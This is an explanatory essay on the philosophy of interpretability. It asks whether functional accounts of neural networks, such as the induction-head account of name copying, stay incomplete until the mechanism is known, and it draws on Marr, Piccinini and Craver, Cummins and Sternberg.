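# Are functional explanations of neural networks incomplete until the mechanism is known?

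## Four levels at which a network's behaviour can be explained

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Engineers set these values with a training procedure that adjusts them repeatedly until the network does well at a task such as predicting the next word of a text. Nobody writes down the steps by which the trained network does this, so anyone who wants to know why it produced a given output has to investigate afterwards. This investigation is the work of a field called interpretability. Its mechanistic branch tries to identify the parts inside a network that produce a behaviour and how they work together.

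Researchers often describe networks less specifically than that. For example, they say that a model finds an earlier match and copies what came next, without identifying the parts that do this. This is a functional explanation, which takes a capacity, meaning something the system can do, and gives the steps by which the system does it. Some philosophers and interpretability researchers think such explanations are adequate only if somebody later identifies the parts. Others think they can explain as they stand. The dispute began before modern AI, over explanations in psychology and neuroscience, where the parts were hard to observe.

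Thompson (2021), in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, observes that a researcher can read every parameter and intermediate value of an artificial network, and so knows exactly which function it computes. People still feel that there is more to learn. Thompson takes this as a sign that they have further goals, for which the network remains opaque. He adds that an explanation is always of a particular phenomenon, such as why a pendulum swings, and not of an object as a whole. Different accounts are easier to compare if they all address the same phenomenon.

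### A name that comes back

A language model processes a story that mentions "Mr Dursley". When the text reaches "Mr D" some sentences later, the model gives "ursley" a high probability of coming next. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied cases like this in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), using the first paragraph of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*.

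The behavioural level describes a network by its inputs and outputs alone. Here the description is that the model repeats names that have already occurred. This needs checking, because a large model may have memorised the book and would then complete "Mr D" without any earlier mention of the name. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar problem with a pop lyric. Its small model predicted the right word only when the line appeared a second time, while the much larger GPT-NeoX-20B had memorised the song and, given more context, could predict the word on its first appearance. Researchers could distinguish repetition from memorisation by testing the model on an invented surname, without looking inside the network.

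Careful behavioural work can reveal a lot. Holtzman and Tan (2025), in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, defend it as a science in its own right. One of their examples is a model that could decode a simple shift cipher but had trouble encoding text in the same cipher. Prompts alone were enough to establish this surprising regularity, but they left open what the model does differently in the two directions.

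The functional level describes the steps, or sub-capacities, by which a system exercises a capacity, without naming the parts that perform them. The steps for the repeated name are to find an earlier occurrence of the current piece of text and then copy whatever followed it. Researchers write the rule as [A][B] … [A] → [B]. This is more specific than "it repeats names", and it could be false. Elhage and colleagues found that models with a single layer copy in a cruder way, by boosting earlier words that could plausibly come next. Both procedures give the same answer on "Mr D", but they give different answers on random text, where no word is a more plausible successor than any other. When Elhage and colleagues fed a two-layer model a random sequence repeated three times, the relevant components still picked out the item that had followed the current one last time, as the match-and-copy account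 predicts.

### Inside a transformer

A circuit-level explanation describes which components of the trained network perform which steps, and how they connect. Understanding it requires a few facts about transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models.

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The Alignment Forum post *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* studies a small model that splits "Dursley" into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and then keeps one running vector for each position in the text. Elhage and colleagues call this running vector the residual stream. Each layer reads from it and adds its own result, so later layers can use what earlier layers wrote unless something deletes it. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the current position into a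 score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

Between input and output, some layers (called MLP layers) transform the vector at each position separately. They hold about two thirds of the parameters of a standard transformer, but the example can do without them. Attention layers move information from one position to another, and the example depends on them entirely. An attention layer consists of several heads working in parallel. At every position each head computes three vectors from the residual stream: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, which gives a high number wherever query and key match, and rescales the results into weights that add up to one. Researchers say that the head "attends" to the positions with large weights. In symbols,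 the head adds the following to the stream at position i:

W_O · Σ_j A_ij · W_V · x_j, where A_ij = softmax_j(q_i · k_j)

Here x_j is the residual stream at position j, q and k are queries and keys, softmax is the rescaling, and W_V and W_O are matrices fixed by training. The weights A determine where the head takes information from. The two matrices determine what information it takes and what effect that information has at its destination. Elhage and colleagues stress that one can study the role of the weights separately from that of the matrices.

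Now for "Mr Dursley … Mr D". The simplest circuit that produces the behaviour has two heads in different layers.

1. In the earlier layer, a *previous-token head* attends from each position to the one just before it and copies information about the token it finds there. At the first "urs" it writes, in effect, "the token before this one was D". The vector at that position now carries two facts, the identity of its own token and the identity of its predecessor.
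2. In the later layer, an *induction head* is at work at the second "D". Its query comes from the current token, "D". Its keys come from what the previous-token head wrote. Query and key therefore match at the position whose predecessor was "D", which is the first "urs", and the head attends there.
3. The induction head's value carries the identity of the token at that position, and its output raises the score of "urs".

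After the model emits "urs", that becomes the current token, and the same operation leads to "ley". According to Elhage and colleagues, this works because the keys reflect the text shifted by one token. One-layer models can't do this because an earlier head must put the information about "D" at "urs" before the key there is formed. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson, Elhage and colleagues later looked for such heads in models of many sizes and found that they form within a narrow window early in training.

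The physical-level description covers the arithmetic, the software and the chip, and doesn't mention heads matching anything. The chip multiplies matrices, and the usual software stacks the outputs of all the heads in a layer and multiplies them by one big matrix because this is efficient. Elhage and colleagues show that the result equals the sum of separate contributions from each head. They prefer the separated form because people can reason about it, though they note that running a model in some of their rewritten forms would be "horribly inefficient". The equality holds for exact numbers, but real hardware rounds numbers to limited precision, often 16 bits or fewer, so two mathematically equivalent programs can give slightly different scores. These differences don't change the output here, because "urs" scores far above the other candidates, but they could if two candidates were nearly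 tied.

### Marr's three levels

The four levels above correspond only roughly to the levels that the vision scientist David Marr first set out with Tomaso Poggio in the 1970s, which still organise much of cognitive science. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) recommends a version of Marr's scheme for neural networks. Marr's computational level describes what a system does and why. The algorithmic level describes how it does it, in terms of representations and operations on them, and the implementational level describes how the physical system realises those operations.

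| Level | Account of "Mr D" → "ursley" | Nearest of Marr's levels |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | The model repeats names that have occurred | Computational, without the "why" |
| Functional | Find an earlier match, copy what followed | Algorithmic, in outline |
| Circuit | Previous-token head supplies keys to an induction head | Algorithmic and implementational |
| Physical | Matrix products at limited precision on a chip | Implementational |

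Marr's top level includes a reason for the behaviour, which a record of inputs and outputs lacks. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (2025) gives such a reason for this example. A model's training text mixes many sources. In one book "Mr" leads to "Dursley" and in another to "Wonka". The first appearance of a name indicates which kind of text this is, so a predictor that repeats the name later will do better. This partly explains why training would produce a network that repeats names, without describing the network's steps or parts. The explanation doesn't clearly fit any of the four levels, which is a reason not to treat "behavioural" and "computational" as synonyms.

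A different problem arises at the middle levels, where one functional description can fit two algorithms. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes a second circuit with the same function. In it, an earlier head at the second "D" finds the first "D" and fetches its *position*, and the induction head uses this to attend to the token after that first "D". The circuit described above compares tokens, whereas this one passes along a position. A programmer would call them two algorithms, so they already differ at Marr's algorithmic level, yet "find an earlier match, copy what followed" is true of both. A more detailed functional description could separate them without naming any heads. How much a functional account covers therefore depends on its grain, meaning how finely it divides up the process.

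Marr's implementational level splits in two in artificial networks. In a brain, the components that carry out a step are pieces of tissue, so describing them means describing something physical. An attention head, however, is a set of matrices, and it remains the same head when the model runs on a different kind of chip. Artificial networks therefore have a level of parts between the algorithm and the hardware, and most work in mechanistic interpretability takes place at that level.

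The circuit level can also be described at different scales. Vilas and colleagues point out that researchers can describe the implementation in terms of neurons, circuits or whole modules, and that this choice is independent of Marr's levels. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that no single level has a special claim to the word "mechanistic". Philosophers of science usually define a mechanism as a set of parts and activities whose organisation produces a phenomenon, and mechanisms can contain smaller mechanisms. For example, "the head attends to the matching position" is a simple activity in the two-head circuit, but the head does this through a smaller mechanism of queries, keys and products.

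More detail does not always improve understanding. Elhage and colleagues worked out the complete effect of each attention head in a one-layer model as a table with a row and a column for every token. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, one such table has some 2.5 billion entries. They say that no algorithmic mystery remains in that model, but that it contains far too much for a person to hold in mind.

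### Placeholders

In Molière's play *The Imaginary Invalid*, examiners ask a candidate for a medical degree why opium puts people to sleep. He replies that it contains a dormitive virtue, a power to make people sleep. Philosophers have long used this reply as the standard example of an explanation that only renames what it should explain. "The model answered the question because it has reasoning ability" is the same sort of explanation. "Reasoning ability" here is a placeholder that refers to whatever produces the behaviour without describing it.

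Placeholders have a little value. The doctor at least implies that the cause lies in the opium and not in the patient's expectations, and someone who credits a model with reasoning ability may mean to deny that the answer was in its training data. But such a term doesn't explain how the opium or the model works, and it gives no reason to expect the model to succeed on one problem and fail on another.

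A functional analysis is supposed to do better by breaking a capacity into simpler ones and explaining how they fit together. Finding a match and copying are each simpler than continuing a story. The analysis also has consequences that nobody put into it and that don't follow from "it repeats names". For example, if copying depends on a match with the current token, this process should boost a name that occurred earlier only when the current token also came right before that name earlier in the text.

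It is easy to mistake a placeholder for an explanation. If someone says that a model parses the question, reasons about it and then writes up the answer, this looks like an analysis because it has three steps in order. But the middle step is as hard to understand as the capacity it was meant to explain. Whether an account avoids the kind of empty explanation Molière mocked depends on the content of its steps rather than their number.

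Vilas and colleagues also criticise many interpretability studies for locating a component that matters for a behaviour without specifying how it operates. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues acknowledge this limit of localisation, which they define as identifying which parts matter, leaving aside what those parts compute. An engineer who learns that head 5 in layer 1 is responsible for completing the name knows where to intervene, but still lacks an explanation of how the model completes it.

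### Three senses of "promissory"

An explanation is promissory if its worth depends on detail still to come. People who criticise functional explanations as promissory can mean quite different things.

On the harshest reading, a functional account is *empty*, meaning that it explains nothing until the mechanistic detail is known. This criticism is fair to the dormitive virtue and to "reasoning ability", and it would be serious if it applied to functional analyses in general. It applies poorly to the match-and-copy account, which already excludes a rival procedure and makes predictions about random text.

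A milder reading is that the account is *partial*, meaning that what it says is right but something that belongs in the explanation is missing. This is the natural way to read the claim that a functional analysis is a mechanism sketch, a description of a mechanism with gaps in it. Circuit accounts can be partial too, and researchers have measured this for induction heads. The Alignment Forum post tested the two-head circuit in a two-layer model by leaving the real text on every path that the account treats as relevant and feeding unrelated text into the induction heads along all the others. If the account had been complete, the model's predictions would have been just as good, but they kept only 35% of the benefit that the induction heads normally bring. The figure rose to 86% once the researchers let the heads draw on the last three tokens and allowed for several other first-layer heads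 that mostly pass on the current token.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested a model of the same design on ordinary text, using a measure in which gains on some tokens cannot cancel losses on others. They got 28.2% for the minimal account and 73.5% for their most refined one. One of their additions also affects the functional description. They propose that one of the two induction heads also does what they call parroting, which means promoting tokens that have appeared before and tend to recur, whether or not the preceding token matches. Larger models seem to have another route as well. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) distinguishes heads that copy token by token from heads that copy the meaning of a whole word, which matter for translation. "Find an earlier match, copy what followed" remains a true description of part of what goes on.

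On the remaining reading, the account is *unconfirmed*, meaning that it may well explain the behaviour but nobody has yet shown that it is correct. Olsson and colleagues propose that induction heads produce most of in-context learning, which they define as the general tendency of language models to predict later tokens in a text better than earlier ones. For small models consisting only of attention layers, they rate their evidence as strong and causal, because they could remove the heads and watch the ability decline. For large models, they rate it as medium and correlational. They could not trace the wiring there, so they defined an induction head by what it does on repeated random tokens. In a large model, then, the term "induction head" identifies a component's function and leaves its mechanism open.

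An explanation can be partial or unconfirmed, and the two problems call for different work. The two-head account of the small model is partial, and close testing revealed its gaps. The proposal about large models is unconfirmed. It might be complete and correct, but testing it requires interventions on large models, and more detail about what it claims would not help much. Some of the testing can be done without examining the network's internals. Trying a made-up surname or a string of random tokens will eliminate several rival accounts of "Mr D", though it cannot distinguish the circuit that compares tokens from the one that passes along a position if both produce the same output.

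## The view that a functional explanation is an unfinished mechanism

Theories of how a mind or a machine works often mention inner signals, messages or commands. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, observed that anyone who uses such words takes out a loan of intelligence. A message has no effect unless something reads it, so the theorist has also assumed a reader clever enough to understand it, and must later explain that reader in simpler terms. Otherwise the theory still contains a little man whose intelligence needs explaining as much as the original system's did.

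Dennett recommended describing inner events as messages, even though this assumes something can understand them, and then looking for mechanisms that would respond to them appropriately. The account of the two-head circuit for "Mr Dursley" did this. It first described a previous-token head as writing "the token before this one was D" at the position of "urs", as though something later on would have to read a sentence. It then explained the reading as a multiplication of queries and keys, which doesn't require anything in the network to understand English.

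Successful predictions don't reveal the mechanism. Dennett was willing to bet that if he asked a thousand American mathematicians for seven times five, more than nine hundred would say thirty-five. He expected the same of any Martians we could talk to. He assumed only that those answering were well designed for arithmetic, so winning the bet wouldn't support any particular account of how they multiply. Likewise, a language model's correct products don't support any particular account of how it multiplies.

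Someone could accept all this and still see no need to identify physical parts, which the view that a functional explanation is an unfinished mechanism requires. Dennett allowed that one can explain a chess computer by its design, as a set of strategy-generators and consequence-testers, whatever it is made of. If those can be broken down into steps simple enough to need no intelligence, the explanation no longer seems to presuppose any.

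### Piccinini and Craver's argument

For several decades, most philosophers of psychology thought that psychological explanation did not need neuroscience. Boone and Piccinini (2015), in *The cognitive neuroscience revolution*, trace this view to an analogy with digital computers. A computer runs many programs on the same hardware, so one can study a program and ignore the machine. Hilary Putnam wrote in 1975, "We could be made of Swiss cheese and it wouldn't matter." Robert Cummins developed the standard account of functional analysis, which breaks a capacity down into simpler ones.

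Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver rejected this separation in a 2011 paper on integrating psychology and neuroscience. In a blog post announcing the paper, *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches*, Piccinini described functional analyses as "elliptical mechanistic explanations", meaning mechanistic explanations with something left out.

1. Psychologists explain capacities by functional analysis.
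2. A functional analysis represents a capacity as depending on organised sub-capacities. A mechanistic explanation represents the same dependence, since it describes what the parts of the system do together.
3. A sub-capacity belongs in the explanation only if particular components, or particular arrangements of them, exhibit it.
4. A functional analysis leaves out structural facts about those components, such as what they are and how they connect.
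5. If someone adds the missing structure, the result is a complete mechanistic explanation.
6. Functional analyses are therefore incomplete mechanistic explanations, and so are the psychological explanations that consist of them.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that components must exhibit the sub-capacities. Suppose a network adds 36 and 59. One could divide this into adding 50 and then 9, or into adding 29 and then 30. Both give 95, but if nothing in the network ever produces the intermediate sums, 86 or 65, neither explains how this network adds. Piccinini and Craver argue that one can divide a capacity in any number of ways, and that only facts about components make some of those divisions real.

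They think a finished explanation contains both functions and structures, so the functional analysis remains part of it. Boone and Piccinini also reject the idea that the lowest level explains everything. A molecular event in the brain explains behaviour only through its effects on neurons, circuits and larger systems, so an explanation that skips those is at best partial. By the same reasoning, knowing that one parameter of a network matters for an answer would explain little of how the network arrives at it.

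*Psychology and Neuroscience. The Distinctness Question*, an article in the journal *Erkenntnis*, is sympathetic to Piccinini and Craver's conclusion but disputes their argument for it. They apply their claim to several sorts of functional analysis, including what they call task analysis and boxology. A task analysis divides a capacity of the whole system into simpler ones, as when following a recipe involves reading it and recognising the ingredients. A boxology divides the system into components identified by their jobs, such as a store of familiar faces. The article argues that only boxologies can be mechanism sketches, because a task analysis attributes capacities such as reading the recipe to the whole cook and nothing to the cook's parts. By this division, "The model finds a match and copies what followed" is a task analysis, and it becomes a boxology once someone posits a match-finder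 inside the model.

The article mainly objects that Piccinini and Craver give reasons why psychologists *should* support their analyses with evidence about components, and then conclude that the analyses already *are* descriptions of mechanisms. That conclusion doesn't follow, because reasons to seek a kind of evidence don't establish what an explanation is about. The article suggests checking the field's history to see whether psychologists have in fact replaced functional terms with terms for neural structures as they learned more. One could ask the same question about interpretability, where researchers did go on to find heads that perform the matching and the copying, at least in small models.

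### Sketches and conjectures

Craver, in *When mechanistic models explain* (2006), had already set out the scale of completeness on which the argument relies. The lowest level consists of models that reproduce a system's inputs and outputs but reveal nothing about its insides. Mechanism sketches come next. They have gaps, which may be marked with question marks or covered with filler terms such as "encode", "process" or "represent". Filler terms are harmless unless people forget that they stand for work still to be done and mistake them for knowledge of what happens. Mechanism schemas, which abstract from the particulars to varying degrees, fall between sketches and complete descriptions. An ideally complete model would include everything relevant to every aspect of the phenomenon. Craver thinks that hardly any such models exist, and that one would be too unwieldy to help anyone understand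 the phenomenon.

A separate scale measures how well evidence supports a model. A how-possibly model describes parts that could produce the behaviour, though its author may not know whether they exist. A how-plausibly model fits what researchers know about the system, and a how-actually model describes the parts that actually produce the behaviour. Craver illustrates the difference with a pair of sticks marked with logarithmic scales, which multiply correctly but not in the way most people do.

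The two scales, detail and accuracy, are independent. Before anyone looks inside a language model, the circuit that compares tokens and the circuit that passes along a position are both how-possibly accounts of the "Mr Dursley" example. A researcher could specify every matrix in either circuit and still be wrong about the model in question. It is also possible to be right that the model matches and copies while knowing nothing about its heads.

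Craver's main case is the action potential, the brief electrical pulse that travels along a nerve cell. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published an equation for the current across the membrane of a squid's giant axon:

I = C_M · dV/dt + G_K · n⁴ · (V − V_K) + G_Na · m³h · (V − V_Na) + G_l · (V − V_l)

The first term is the current that charges the membrane. The others are the currents carried by potassium, by sodium and by the remaining ions. Each G is a maximum conductance, and each bracket is the difference between the voltage and the value at which that current would stop. The quantities n, m and h change with voltage and time, and determine how easily potassium and sodium get through. Hodgkin and Huxley used this equation to derive the form, threshold and speed of the pulse, among other things, and won a Nobel Prize for it.

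They still insisted that the equation was only an empirical description of how the membrane's permeability changes. They had a mechanism in mind for sodium, in which three particles must move into place to open a path and a fourth can block it, so that m³h would be the probability that the path is open. But they wrote that the success of the equations was no evidence for this mechanism, because equations of a very different form would probably have predicted the pulse equally well. Researchers later found proteins in the membrane that form channels for particular ions and change shape to let them through. Craver thinks that only this discovery turned the model of the action potential into an explanation, though he grants that physiologists in 1952 could already partly explain it from what they knew about ions and membranes.

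Craver admits that the opinions of two scientists can't settle what ought to count as an explanation, so he also offers a practical argument. Someone who knows the mechanism can say what would happen under a wider range of conditions, including those in which the usual regularity breaks down. He illustrates this with Daniel Povinelli's experiments on chimpanzees, which had to use a stick to push a peanut out of a clear tube with a small trap in its floor. Three of seven learned to insert the stick at the end farthest from the peanut. They kept doing this when Povinelli turned the tube over, so that the trap was on top and harmless, which suggests that they didn't understand why their rule worked.

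Someone who knows only that a model finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it can predict how the model will respond to new text. Predicting what would happen if an engineer deleted a particular head from the first layer requires knowing the two-head circuit, in which the induction head depends on the previous-token head for its keys. This is a good reason to want to know the circuit, but a weaker reason to call the functional explanation incomplete, since a person who asked only about new text already has an answer.

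A reader's comment under Piccinini's post supports this point with Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's work on puzzles in which letters stand for digits. According to the comment, their account predicted with about 90% accuracy how people would tackle the puzzles, a result that is hard to dismiss as luck. The reader concedes to Piccinini that a purely functional account can show how the number of steps grows with the size of a problem but can't give the actual timing without facts about the system that carries out the steps.

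### The mapping requirement

Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, turned this outlook into a test. They argue that a model explains a phenomenon, rather than merely redescribing it, only if elements of the model plausibly map onto elements of the mechanism. The model's variables must correspond to components, activities or features of their organisation, and the dependencies among the variables must correspond to causal relations among those components. Philosophers call this the model-to-mechanism mapping requirement, or 3M. Cao and Yamins have since proposed a revised version.

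The match-and-copy account passes the test in the simple two-layer case. Its variable for the position of the earlier match corresponds to the induction head's attention weights, and its variable for the token that followed corresponds to the head's effect on the scores. The dependency is also causal, because changing where the head attends changes which token it promotes. A rival account in which the model tallies how often each name has appeared might predict many of the same words, but it would fail the test unless researchers found something in the network that held the tally.

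Siegel and Craver (2023), in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, require a model to reveal only *some* details of the mechanism. They apply this requirement to constitutive explanations, which explain how a system's own workings give rise to a phenomenon, but not to explanations by earlier causes. In their example, a balloon popped because Anna had been heating it with a hair dryer. The ideal gas law, pV = nRT, relates a gas's pressure and volume to its temperature, so it helps to explain why the balloon popped even though it doesn't mention molecules. But it doesn't explain why gases expand when heated, because it only restates that fact in mathematics.

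The same distinction removes some of the apparent disagreement about neural networks. If a user asks why a model wrote "ursley" in a particular output, it may be enough to answer that the name appeared earlier in the text and that the model tends to repeat names. Mechanists can accept this answer because it cites a cause. If the user asks why the model repeats names at all, citing that tendency explains nothing, and the mechanist's demand for inner workings applies.

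### Which details count

Critics often accuse mechanists of always preferring more detail. Ross (2015), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation*, reads Kaplan and Craver as holding that a model becomes more explanatory as it includes more relevant detail. An unrestricted preference for detail would be awkward, because a list of every voltage on a chip would then explain "ursley" better than the two-head circuit does. Craver denies holding any such view, in correspondence reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*. He points out that he has long said that an ideally complete explanation would be unwieldy, and that scientists leave details out for legitimate practical reasons.

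In their 2020 paper *Are More Details Better?*, Craver and Kaplan replied more fully. They argued that details improve an explanation only if they are relevant to the phenomenon, and that one should state the phenomenon as a contrast to make clear what the details must be relevant to. For example, one might ask why the model wrote "urs" rather than another token. Rounding on the chip makes no difference to that, so an explanation loses nothing by omitting it. Rounding would belong in the explanation only if it had decided a near-tie.

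This answers the crude charge but not Ross's more careful wording, which already includes the word "relevant". Mechanists still hold that a complete explanation contains every relevant factor, and that omitting one is a matter of convenience. That will not satisfy philosophers who think leaving out detail can itself improve an explanation.

### Rumana's narrower argument

Weiskopf, Barrett and Shapiro have all objected that a functional account can explain without naming any parts. Rumana (2025), in *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument*, concedes much to them and defends a narrower version of the argument. She also relies on a weaker general principle than Piccinini and Craver, who seem to assume that two explanations are of the same kind if and only if they represent the same kind of dependency. Rumana needs only the "if", which leaves people free to classify explanations in other ways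 too, for instance by the mathematics they use.

She first concedes that a general explanation of a *type* of behaviour has good reason to describe the functional pattern and leave out the structure. Different objects can perform the same function, so the pattern may be stable across cases in which the structure varies.

She makes another concession about single events when the question is contrastive. Mentioning the poison is enough to explain why Socrates died rather than lived. Her scientific example, taken from Shapiro, is Saul Sternberg's memory experiment of the 1960s. Sternberg gave people a list of numbers, showed them a test number after a delay, and asked whether it had been on the list. They took equally long whether or not the number was on the list. If they had stopped searching as soon as they found a match, they would on average have answered faster when there was one. Sternberg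 concluded that they checked the test number against the whole list every time. His conclusion explains why the two times were equal rather than different without mentioning the brain, and Rumana says she struggles to see what mentioning it would add.

The remaining case is the explanation of a single event in full, with no contrast to narrow the question. Such an explanation has to include everything that made a difference to any aspect of the event. The objects involved and their activities both made a difference, so there is no principled reason to include one and leave out the other. Rumana thinks Piccinini and Craver are right that, in this case, a purely functional account would be a sketch of a mechanistic one.

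Rumana cites a passage in which Craver and Kaplan say that a phenomenon such as working memory has many features and that explaining it means explaining them all. This is in slight tension with the reply about relevant detail, which depended on stating phenomena as contrasts. Perhaps the two can be reconciled by treating a whole phenomenon as a bundle of contrasts. Some of these, such as why a behaviour disappears when one part is damaged but survives when another is, call for structural answers, while others, like Sternberg's, don't. A functional account could then completely answer one question about a phenomenon without completely explaining the phenomenon.

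Rumana's defence covers only total explanations of single events, which interpretability researchers rarely want. When Olsson and colleagues claim that induction heads produce most of in-context learning in models of many sizes, they are explaining a type of behaviour across many systems. An engineer investigating a single bad answer is explaining one event, but usually wants to know only why the model gave that answer instead of a good one.

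Even on the narrow ground, Rumana sees a way out for the other side, through the notion of a task. Sternberg's instructions determined which of two levers it was correct to pull on each trial. A functional analysis of his experiment explains how people got the answer *right*, and to do so it has to match the steps inside the person to the structure of the task. For example, the marks on the paper form digits, and the person registers those digits; the test number is or isn't on the list, and the person identifies which. If standards of correctness exist independently of the mechanism, no list of the mechanism's parts includes them, so a functional analysis represents something that a mechanistic explanation lacks. The argument stands if being correct just means doing what the mechanism does or evolved to do. Rumana favours independence but doesn't claim to have proved it, and she expects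 many philosophers of science to resist. Addition is a favourable case for her, since it is natural to say that arithmetic makes 95 the right answer to 36 plus 59, whatever a given network outputs.

### The mechanist programme for AI

Putnam's remark about Swiss cheese applies quite well to the chip that runs a neural network, but not to the network's attention heads, which stay the same from chip to chip. A mechanist about AI can therefore agree that the hardware seldom matters and still insist that a complete explanation must describe the circuit. This demand is also more practical for neural networks than it was in psychology, because researchers can read and alter every value in a network, which they can't do in a living brain.

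Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook brought the philosophical programme to AI in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They argue that much work on explainable AI follows a divide-and-conquer strategy, which fails to show how a trained system works as a whole, and that safety requires understanding the whole system. They recommend the coordinated discovery strategies that biologists use to work out how a complex organism is organised. Marcin Rabiza's *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2026) describes such a strategy. Researchers decompose a network's behaviour into operations, localise the operations in components such as neurons, layers or circuits, and then recombine them to see how they produce the behaviour. Rabiza illustrates the strategy with research by OpenAI and Anthropic on image recognition and language models.

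Both proposals give functions a large role. Kästner and Crook look for a system's functional organisation, and Rabiza looks for functionally relevant components. Researchers often identify the parts of a network by what they do, as the name "previous-token head" shows. This fits Piccinini and Craver's claim that a finished explanation includes functions as well as structures. But because parts are identified this way, a functional label such as "name detector" can still be a filler term even when it is attached to a component.

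In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi make the demand for a mechanism part of their definition of the field. They define mechanistic interpretability as producing explanations that are model-level (about the network itself), ontic (referring to things that really exist in it), causal-mechanistic (tracing how causes lead to effects) and falsifiable (able to be shown wrong). A match-and-copy account based only on prompts could be falsifiable, but it wouldn't meet the definition until someone tied the steps to something inside the model. The definition determines which explanations belong to the field, but not whether other accounts explain anything. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that the field can succeed only if a conjecture they call the principle of explanatory optimism is true. Roughly, it holds that humans can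 understand the explanations that networks contain.

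## The view that a functional explanation can be complete

Defenders of functional explanation think that physical detail is often irrelevant. Jerry Fodor made the classic case in a 1974 paper on the special sciences, meaning those other than basic physics. One of his examples was Gresham's law, the economic principle that bad money drives out good. The law covers exchanges of shells, banknotes and signed cheques. A physicist could describe each exchange, but the descriptions would have nothing interesting in common, so anyone who worked only from them would miss the pattern. Fodor thought that psychology was similar. Creatures with very different brains might remember or reason in the same way, and a psychological law could hold for all of them. Philosophers call this multiple realisation, because different mechanisms realise, or carry out, the same function.

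In *The explanatory autonomy of cognitive models*, Weiskopf distinguishes two kinds of independence that people in Fodor's tradition claim for psychology. Taxonomic autonomy means that psychologists may divide the mind into stores, processes and representations that don't line up with the parts neuroscientists recognise. Explanatory autonomy means that models built from these elements can explain psychological phenomena by themselves. Taxonomic autonomy doesn't establish explanatory autonomy, because a mechanist can agree that "short-term memory" corresponds to no single region of the brain and still want to know what the brain does when someone remembers a phone number.

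### Explaining a capacity by simpler capacities

Fodor's argument gives psychologists a reason to ignore brains, but it doesn't show how a description of functions explains anything. Cummins tried to show this with functional analysis, which breaks a capacity into simpler ones that can still belong to the whole system. He thought such an analysis explains more when the simpler capacities are much less sophisticated than the original and different in kind from it, and when they must be organised in a complex way to produce it.

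In *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation*, Weiskopf recounts one of Cummins's examples. Someone who stares at a bright shape and then looks at a wall sees an afterimage, which seems to shrink as the person walks towards the wall. The analysis credits people with the ability to register the size of an image on the retina, judge how far away a thing is, and work out its size from the two. In the simplest version, apparent size is proportional to retinal image size multiplied by distance. An ordinary object's retinal image grows as one approaches, which cancels the change in distance, so the object seems to stay the same size. The afterimage covers a fixed patch of the retina, so only the distance changes, and at half the distance the afterimage should look half as big. The analysis accounts for the effect and its direction without mentioning any part of the brain.

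Cummins guarded against the arbitrary divisions that worried Piccinini and Craver by requiring independent evidence for each simpler capacity. Someone who explains a child's long division by the ability to copy, multiply and add, for example, has to show that the child can do those things separately. This rules out some invented analyses, though not those whose steps the child can perform but doesn't use when dividing.

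David Barrett, who defends the separation between psychological and mechanistic explanation, thinks behaviour can often settle which procedure a system uses. He draws on Cummins's idea of incidental effects, which are by-products of how a system does something. Suppose two machines multiply 24 by 36. One adds up 24 copies of 36, and the other adds 4 × 36 to 20 × 36. Both get 864. But if the problem becomes 48 × 36, the first machine needs about twice as long, while the second still has only two products to work out, so timing the machines can tell them apart.

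Barrett considers the objection that a machine could disguise its method by using the quicker one, calculating how long the slower one would have taken, and waiting that long to answer. He replies that an experimenter might find a task that disrupts the timing, and that an explanation with a built-in deception is in any case less parsimonious. The objection does show that behavioural evidence is never conclusive, but neither is evidence about the brain. Timing is less useful for language models, because a transformer sends every token through the same number of layers however hard the sum is, but errors can provide similar evidence. A model that adds digit by digit, carrying as it goes, might be expected to fail more often on sums with long chains of carries.

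### Sternberg's memory search

The best-known use of incidental effects is the memory experiment that Rumana took from Shapiro. Sternberg first reported it in 1966 and discussed it at length in 1969. His lists had between one and six digits, and the test digit appeared two seconds after the last of them. People pulled one lever for "yes" and another for "no", as quickly as they could without making mistakes. They were almost always right, so their accuracy revealed nothing about how they did it. Their response times were much more informative. On average they took about

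397 + 38n milliseconds,

where n is the number of digits on the list. That is 435 milliseconds for a single digit and 625 for six. The rise per digit was about the same whether or not the test digit had been on the list.

Sternberg inferred the steps of the search from these times. If people could check the test digit against the whole list at once, with no loss of speed, their response times would not increase with the length of the list. The straight line suggests that each extra digit adds one comparison lasting about 38 milliseconds. The remaining 397 milliseconds would cover everything else, such as seeing the test digit and pulling the lever.

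He concluded that people check the whole list every time because the times for "yes" answers rose as steeply with list length as the times for "no" answers. If the test digit isn't on the list, people have to make all n comparisons. If it is on the list and they stop at the match, they make (n + 1)/2 comparisons on average, which is three and a half for a list of six. The times for "yes" answers would then rise by only 19 milliseconds per digit, half as steeply as the times for "no" answers. Comparing the slopes is safer than comparing the times themselves, because people might be slower to pull one lever than the other.

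Sternberg suggested that an exhaustive search, though it sounds wasteful, could be efficient if comparisons are very fast and checking for a match is slow, because checking once at the end would then be quicker than checking after each comparison.

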